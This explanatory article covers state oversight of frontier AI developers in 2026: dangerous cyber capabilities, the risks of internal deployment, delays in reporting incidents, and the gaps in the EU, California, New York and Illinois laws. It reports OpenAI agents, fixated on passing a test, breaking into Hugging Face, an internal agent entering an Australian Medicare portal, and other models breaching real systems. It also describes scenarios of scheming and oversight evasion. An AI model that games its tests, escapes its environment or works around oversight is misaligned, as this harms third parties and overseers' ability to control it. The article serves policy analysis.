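# Oversight of dangerous AI capabilities held by developers outside state control

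## What does it mean for dangerous AI to be outside state control?

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their day, and private companies build nearly all of them. Five firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI) accounted for the vast majority of frontier development worldwide in May 2026, according to The Next Web. Some of their models have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause mass harm if misused or uncontrolled. The usual examples are carrying out advanced cyberattacks and helping with biological weapons.

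A frontier developer is any organisation that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. State oversight of such a developer is a government's ability to know what the developer is doing, judge how dangerous that is, and make it stop. A developer is outside state control to the extent that the government lacks any of these abilities, so control is usually a matter of degree.

### What a developer holds

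To build an AI model, a developer needs chips, data and people who know how to combine them. The chips are processors that do many calculations at once. The data include text, computer code, images, and tasks whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. A new model starts as a very long list of more or less random numbers. During training, software compares the model's output with what the developer wants, adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this many times. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the numbers to make whatever led to success more likely. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, and a saved copy of them is a checkpoint.

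Engineers call the processing that AI requires "compute". They count it in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) and often express a stock of hardware in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

Training a frontier model occupies a large data centre for weeks or months, but running one copy of the finished model takes a small fraction of that hardware. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can therefore run the model without the training data, the original staff or the developer's permission. The main protections against misuse do little to change this, because developers add them to a model that already has the capability. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Fable,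 the version on general sale, has stricter filters that block tasks such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and pass the request to a weaker model. Approved organisations get Mythos, which has fewer filters.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risk, saw the same separation at OpenAI. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one checkpoint, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. An early variant, with only the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading screening, and OpenAI supplied a corrected one after SecureBio reported the problem. A thief who copied the weights would have no reason to install the filters. This is presumably why OpenAI added checkpoint encryption to its protections for Astra, which Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches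 Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports also include stricter isolation.

### Which dangerous capabilities private models have

The best evidence concerns cyberattack. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated its own model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. The scale belongs to the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties levels of capability to the safeguards a model must have. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

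- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer after the computer's browser opened a web page.

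OpenAI ran these tests on its own product. But the rating obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards and delay the release, which is evidence against reading it as advertising. Irregular, a private security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, found a large but incomplete advance. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, OpenAI had given the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Their system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also rates both models "High", one level lower, for biological and chemical capabilities.

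The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, has since reached a compatible result by its own method. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step range representing a small and weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out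 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

The models had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems, starting with a connection to the network but no login credentials. Nobody told them how. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. The same article sets out the conditions that made the task easier than a real attack:

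- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- No human defenders were watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was off.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant them to work their way towards.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. That seems a fair reading, since the test included no defenders.

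Such skills are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics in scans meant to find and fix flaws in the Firefox browser. Banning the capability would also take it away from defenders.

The evidence on chemical and biological weapons is thinner and rests more heavily on developers' own judgement. Anthropic uses two thresholds. CB-1 concerns help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. In an outside review of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR describes CB-2 as letting a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic treats its model Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and in November it also judged Mythos 5.2 to be below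 CB-2.

For the Mythos 5.2 decision, Anthropic had expert teams work on demanding research problems with the model's help. According to results quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed it.

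Anthropic has also changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold. The threshold once referred to assistance for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet it now, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records the change, which Anthropic calls a clarification. Anthropic is bound by the threshold, but it also wrote it, revised it and decided which models meet it.

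### Knowledge, judgement and the power to stop

Governments can lack any one of the three parts of oversight while having the other two, and the remedy differs in each case.

Officials lack the knowledge they need for oversight when the relevant facts stay inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the gap had lasted 11 months and that Anthropic had downgraded its February assessment. An official who relied on that assessment would have had a more favorable view than the company itself later held. Neither expert staff nor legal powers would have corrected that view without the missing fact.

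A state that does not want to rely on disclosure needs verification, which means gathering evidence that gives one party good reason to believe another is following a rule. One proposed source of this evidence is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records.

A state can misjudge a model's capabilities even when it has access to the model. AISI had access to both Astra models and the skill to build the Zero Energy range, but the range was already out of date as a measure of the frontier on its first day of use. The speed of progress had surprised the institute, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A test that a model passes every time cannot show the upper limit of what the model can do.

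Part of the difficulty is that private companies have most of the experts and computing power. The opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) puts the private share of global AI computing power at nearly 80 percent and says that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. AISI is a partial exception, since it can evidently find out a good deal, but it has trouble keeping up.

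The US Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), is an example of a state body that lacks power over developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but The Next Web reported that it could neither compel a company to submit a model nor block a release. The US government as a whole could still restrict access to models, as it did in June with Fable and Mythos, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

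### Three situations

"Outside state control" can describe three quite different situations.

A **known developer with unseen activities** is one whose existence and main sites governments know about, but some of whose activities they don't. Much of what governments may miss is internal deployment, which is the developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not it releases that model. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. As thezvi points out, the estimate concerned an internal model distinct from the one underlying Mythos 5.2, and outsiders could discuss it because Anthropic had let METR look.

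An unreleased model can still cause harm. OpenAI distinguishes harm by malicious users from harm by a model that takes unauthorised actions, and says the second danger applies to internal development as well as to release. Its own agents had recently taken such actions during a test in July, when they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

**The state may know all it needs to about a developer but be unable or unwilling to stop it.** It may lack a law that applies, or the developer may be in another country. It may also have the power to act but choose not to, because it fears falling behind a rival or wants the product. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the state is unable or unwilling to act, but new legislation would help only if it is unable.

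An **undeclared project** is AI development whose existence or location nobody has disclosed to the authority responsible for overseeing it. Officials can write to a known developer and question its staff, even if the answers are incomplete, but they must first discover that an undeclared project exists. A known developer could also run one, for instance in a data centre it had left out of its records.

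Most foreign developers belong in the category of known developers that a state cannot stop. Which developers count as foreign depends on the state, so a developer may be under tolerable control at home and under none anywhere else. OpenAI, for example, is an American company under American law. Britain's AISI tests its models by arrangement, but the British government has no authority to halt its training runs in the United States. The European Union was in an even weaker position in May 2026, when it was asking for access to Mythos to help its own cyber defence. The United States knows about the Chinese developer DeepSeek but cannot order it to stop training in China.

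Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can spread from known developers to undeclared projects. The developer and the model are typically known, and AISI has tested two recent Chinese examples, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. After release, however, a state cannot retrieve the copies by giving the developer an order. Anyone with sufficient hardware can run a copy privately and train away its refusals without telling any authority, so each user is potentially an undeclared project. Open models currently have the capabilities of somewhat older closed models, though the NCSC expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

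None of these situations has to involve a crime or a hostile developer. The Next Web noted that, under the American arrangements of May 2026, a company that found a dangerous capability in its model could legally decline to submit it for testing and release it anyway. A developer can also act cautiously and still be outside state control. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once it had met new requirements it had set for itself. These steps were prudent, but the company decided when to stop and what would count as safe enough to resume. Hatheway objects to this reliance on the discretion of a few executives, however responsible a particular decision may be.

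A developer outside a state's control may still supply that state. In spring 2026, the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

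## How much can a developer do before a government finds out?

When a company sells access to a model, outsiders learn what it can do as customers complain, researchers probe it, rivals compare it with their own products and journalists write about the results. A model used only inside the company has no customers, release date or public complaints. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a one-way flow of information in which outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

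The model that staff use may also differ from the one on sale. Kwon and Casper report that developers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system can be given permissions no customer would get, such as changing experimental code or starting a training run. Engineers can keep retraining the model and connecting it to other systems without issuing a new version, so what an official learned by examining it might be largely out of date two months later.

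### From training run to release

The earliest outward sign of a new model is hardware. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that large purchases and building projects have so far given outsiders useful signals of progress. But a new data centre shows only how much a developer could train, and gives little idea of which model is in training or what it will be able to do.

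The start of a training run is normally private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early knowledge of a run among the facts a developer would not want competitors to have. The developer's staff know about the run, and a company that rents out the hardware would at least know that its chips were busy. Models in training now sometimes use the internet, so an outsider could also learn of a run if the model did something to their website.

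Once a developer has a checkpoint worth testing, it may invite a government institute or private evaluator to examine the model. AISI and CAISI have seen unreleased models this way. A developer has less reason to invite evaluators to examine a research prototype that it never plans to sell.

Internal use gives more people access to a model, including employees and perhaps contractors, any of whom could disclose what they learn. California also requires large developers to send quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though the summaries need not include the underlying test data. Paying users and most independent researchers get access only when the model is released.

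Developers can have a model long before they release it. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Its Voice Engine was ready in late 2022 and reached the public in early 2024, a delay that the primer commends as cautious. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. There is no sign that anyone was harmed in these intervals, but a government that relied on product launches to follow the frontier would have been about six months or more behind.

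### Why unseen use might be dangerous

Testing just before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post from January 2025, argues that powerful AI is different because it can harm the public while still inside the company. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers.

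METR points out that theft is the hardest of these dangers to undo. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it off the market, and can stop staff from misusing it by halting internal use. But the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the company keeps them, even if nobody is running the model.

The Apollo primer also explains why developers might never release their most capable models. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a developer might earn more by using a model that could do their job than by selling it. Selling it would also give competitors the same help. The usual commercial reasons for adding safeguards, such as reputation and customer trust, are weaker when the only users are staff.

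Such a model could speed up its own replacement. The primer illustrates this with an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, meaning that the same result takes a third of the computing power a year later. If AI researchers raised that yearly factor from 3 to 9, what used to be a year's progress would take half a year, because 9^0.5 = 3.

The primer calls this tripling the rate of progress, but a yearly factor of 9 instead of 3 is a doubling of speed, because 9 is 3 squared. A true tripling would give a yearly factor of 27 and fit a year's progress into four months. A doubling no longer sounds far-fetched. METR's estimate for Anthropic was nearly that high, though it may not measure quite the same thing. The argument's more dramatic claim is that each improved model then takes over the research and speeds it up again. Whether that happens depends on how far better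 ideas can make up for a fixed supply of chips to test them on, which the arithmetic doesn't settle.

If the loop did take hold, governments might not see it. The gains would come from software, so they would not have to involve new buildings or a surge in chip orders that outsiders could notice. People inside the company would also have less time to check each model, since developers would want to replace it as soon as a better one existed. Stix and colleagues fear that a company, or a few people within it, could gain great power this way before anyone outside noticed.

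Their other main scenario is loss of control through scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers do not share. They imagine a model with the broad task of improving AI research. It runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its instructions. Each time it quietly works around one, it gets more done, so training rewards the evasion. Eventually the model habitually seeks resources and avoids oversight, while its developers, pleased with the results, give it more freedom.

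In 2025 the evidence for this came from controlled experiments, in which models schemed rather incompetently. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was closer to a real case. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, a step in the primer's story. But the agents' aim was narrow. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving a test, and they broke into another company to find the answers. The episode strongly supports METR's claim that a model can harm outsiders before release, but it is much weaker evidence that models would patiently accumulate power inside a company.

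### Could a developer keep the secret?

A frontier developer probably couldn't hide much for long. It needs revenue to pay for chips, so it has to release products. Its staff talk to friends, journalists and future employers. It also needs governments' help to protect its weights against foreign spies, which gives it a reason to tell them what it has.

Commercial pressure leads developers to disclose some facts about their products early. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos, and described its leap in cyber ability, before releasing it. The company also said that its staff had used the model widely and that it had raised their productivity fourfold on average. But the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no product launch would have revealed it.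 According to CyberScoop, only a small number of OpenAI staff used it.

Leaks are also less reliable than they seem. Some are informative, such as the remark about Anthropic's 2022 model, but outsiders can more easily learn that a model exists than what it has been doing. The Next Web reports that an OpenAI team saw models under test reaching the open internet in late May 2026, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI disclosed these details in a technical report at the end of August, three months after the first warning.

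Security concerns can encourage a developer either to disclose its work to a government or to keep it secret. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers might offer transparency in exchange for government help with security and energy, which would inform officials, though perhaps not the public. But METR concedes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret offers some protection from thieves, so a developer worried about spies could reasonably decide to tell as few people as possible.

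So the objection is strong against a secret that has to last for years, such as a known developer hiding its main frontier model, but much weaker against a few weeks or months of silence about a prototype or an accident. Those weeks or months may be all the time that matters. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that, according to Hugging Face's own analysis, the hacking there took place between 9 and 13 July.

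### The delays of 2026

Several developers admitted in 2026 that models being tested had got into other organisations' systems. The table shows when each party found out. "Government" means any public body, and "by" before a date means the party found out on or before that date.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Government knew | Public knew | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September (email sent); 11 September (email read) | 24 September | OpenAI, in a later review |
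| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July (the attack); by 23 July (OpenAI's role) | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI and US government websites | Unclear | Unclear | By late September | Late September | OpenAI, in the same review |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 26 August | Unclear |

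The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. It got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

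Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the figure that most coverage used. That count runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, and the gap is 83 days when both dates are taken from the same country's calendar.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to know about the intrusion. It stopped the intrusion, informed law enforcement and went public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, relays the company's account, in which OpenAI responded to the announcement by asking Hugging Face whether OpenAI had been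 affected. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about a problem its own investigation had found. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*.

The other cases are harder to date. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed breaches of real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its announcement on 30 July and that the tests involved dated back to April. If it noticed the breach, at least one organisation may therefore have waited more than three months for an explanation.

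### Not knowing and not telling

A government may find out late because the developer did not know about an incident or because it knew and did not report it promptly. Both contributed to the Medicare delay. OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done for up to 54 days. It found out after the Hugging Face breach prompted it to review what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI did not email Services Australia until 29 days later.

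Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it waited so that it could give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. The company has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met earlier in September, although Altman may not have known about it. OpenAI did report the breach itself, to an agency that seems not to have noticed anything, so this looks more like slow disclosure than an attempt to hide the breach permanently. But for a month, the Australian government could not protect the portal because OpenAI had put its own investigation first.

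Australia caused some of the later delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber-intelligence agency) and marked the incident as low impact. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email, which suggests that a government can have information for some time before it reaches anyone with the authority to act on it. The public learned of it on 24 September. Before then, the agency's security chief had planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

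The Hugging Face breach involved both ignorance and a failure to act on a warning. OpenAI announced its responsibility one day after making the connection, so it withheld little at that stage. For about a week before that, it did not know that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Yet some of its staff had known since May that models could get out of the test environment, and the tests continued. Better monitoring would have shortened the period of ignorance, but the June alert came from a system that was already working.

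There was also no legal deadline for reporting. A California official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September, with six incident reports. The reports did not include the Medicare breach, because cases that affect third parties go on what the company calls its "Slow Track". Officials in Canberra read about the framework two days later and began to worry that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did.

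Whether Anthropic and Meta disclosed their breaches promptly depends on when each company discovered them. The public dates are consistent with Anthropic learning of the April tests only in late July and disclosing them promptly, or learning of them in April and staying silent for three months.

### The incidents nobody has found

The table can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen, because it includes only those that someone noticed and disclosed. Hugging Face is a technology company with a capable security team, and it counted more than 17,600 hacking actions by one agent. A quieter intrusion into a less watchful organisation could easily have gone unnoticed. Services Australia, which is part of a national government, learned of its own breach from an email.

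The number of known cases also depends on how hard developers look. By 25 September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about its models' behaviour, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal named the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the bodies affected. OpenAI was still reviewing past activity and notifying organisations, and it generally does not disclose their names. A developer that has reported no cases may have better-behaved models, or it may not have searched its records.

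Outside investigators have not filled this gap. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, wrote a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They could explain that incident in far more depth than the public could, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for undiscovered incidents in June or August.

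Statistical methods can estimate how many incidents a search has missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. Similarly, if victims found *a* incidents, developers found *b*, and *m* appeared on both lists, the total would be roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. But this works only if the two searches are independent, and in 2026 they were not, because Hugging Face's discovery prompted the review that uncovered the Medicare breach.

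The method also assumes that every incident could appear on either list. An intrusion into someone else's computers has a victim who might notice it, but an employee who secretly misuses a model, or a research programme that is speeding up faster than the company admits, may leave no trace outside the company. These are among the dangers METR and Apollo described, and a victims' list would miss them however many years it covered.

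## What can the law make a developer disclose or stop?

Four laws set binding duties specifically for developers of the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act has applied to such models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, aligning some key definitions with California's. Whole paragraphs are now identical, so a gap in one state's definitions usually appears in all three.

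The American columns below are based on three statutes: the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties normally above 10^25 FLOP; no revenue threshold | Anyone training a model above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As California |
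| Routine reports | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing the model will reach it; technical documentation | Published safety framework; public report at release; summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months | As California, plus registration every two years | As California, plus yearly registration; framework and yearly independent audit from 2028 |
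| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Purely internal models | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Power to inspect or test | Yes | None in the act | None in the act | None for officials; a private auditor sees company records |
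| Power to order a stop | Can have a model restricted on, or withdrawn from, the EU market | None in the act | None in the act | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California, New York and Illinois mostly collect documents the developer wrote. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also test a model and have it taken off the European market. But no law in the table expressly empowers officials to halt a training run or stop a company's own staff from using a model.

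### Which developers the laws reach

All three states treat a model as "frontier" once its training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, has used more than 10^26 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 50,000 H100s would need about 58 days to reach 10^26 operations and less than six days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the EU threshold covers many models that the states' threshold excludes.

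These thresholds measure how much computing a developer used, which is an imperfect guide to what the model can do. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the Apollo primer's illustration, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using about 1.1 × 10^25, and fall outside the state laws. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and consider whether outsiders could verify which companies they cover, but it can only recommend changes. The Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities are comparable.

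Most of the state duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that spent billions of dollars of investors' money on a model and sold nothing would not qualify. It would still have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not have to register, publish a safety framework or submit summaries of internal-use risks. The main penalty clauses also cover only large developers, so they set no fine for a smaller one that hides an incident.

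Today's leading companies are well above the threshold. The exemption would matter most for a new laboratory that did not release its models, and outsiders would hear least about that kind of developer.

The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. California therefore has little say over what a developer does with its models for federal bodies such as intelligence agencies.

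### What counts as an incident

The reporting deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which all three states define in the same four ways:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, through weapons assistance, crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control.
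- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone is hurt. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under the first definition until the theft led to death or injury, however dangerous the model.

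This explains why a California official could say that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the threshold. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the fourth definition also requires deception of the developer and evidence of increased catastrophic risk, and it is debatable whether the hack involved either. The Medicare breach fits the definition even less well. A shorter deadline would have made no difference in either case, because neither incident would have triggered it.

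For incidents that do qualify, the states set different reporting deadlines and count them from different points. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for a full investigation. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach had qualified, a report would have been due by 15 August under New York's rule and 27 August under California's. The actual email came on 10 September. Where life is in imminent danger, New York also requires the developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that this warning does not replace the 72-hour report.

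Even then, the report would have gone to a state office in America. None of the three laws requires the developer to notify the organisation whose systems its model broke into. The offices may pass reports to other public bodies, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public gets only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

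The EU's rules are broader here. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, which they can voluntarily sign to show compliance, gives more detailed requirements. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code's incident duties cover a model's whole life, so they could apply even if the developer never releases it.

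### What officials can check

The state laws' closest equivalent to a rule on handling dangerous models is the safety framework that each large developer must publish. The framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The state can punish a developer that violates its own published framework.

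This makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company can still rewrite them. It must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason. Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold, described earlier, is the kind of change these laws permit. An official could ask whether Anthropic had explained the change properly, but the laws give officials no authority to restore the old wording.

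The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic's February assessment, which it downgraded after learning that its bioweapons filters had been off, would probably fall within that exception if its writers did not know about the gap. The exception is sensible, because a company that risked a fine for every honest mistake would write as little as possible, but it also means that a state can receive a wrong assessment without anyone having broken the law.

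*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. That is a fair description, since SB 53 provides for no inspections and no way to check developers' summaries against the underlying tests. An attorney general can seek documents in an ordinary investigation or lawsuit, but usually only after something has gone visibly wrong.

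Illinois has tried to solve this with private auditors. From 2028, a large developer must hire one every year to check whether it has complied with the law's transparency duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The law bars auditors with a financial interest in the company and forbids payment that depends on the findings. Auditors can see the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may make them read these on its premises and forbid note-taking. The state normally receives a redacted report.

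Such an audit would catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run. It would be less useful against a company that had promised very little, because the auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is safe. The audits are also further off than some coverage suggests. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a law with audits that takes effect at the start of 2027, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the audit and framework duties begin in a later, second phase.

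New York has gone furthest in building an office to oversee developers. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre could make New York much better at judging both, but the RAISE Act does not oblige developers to give it an unreleased model.

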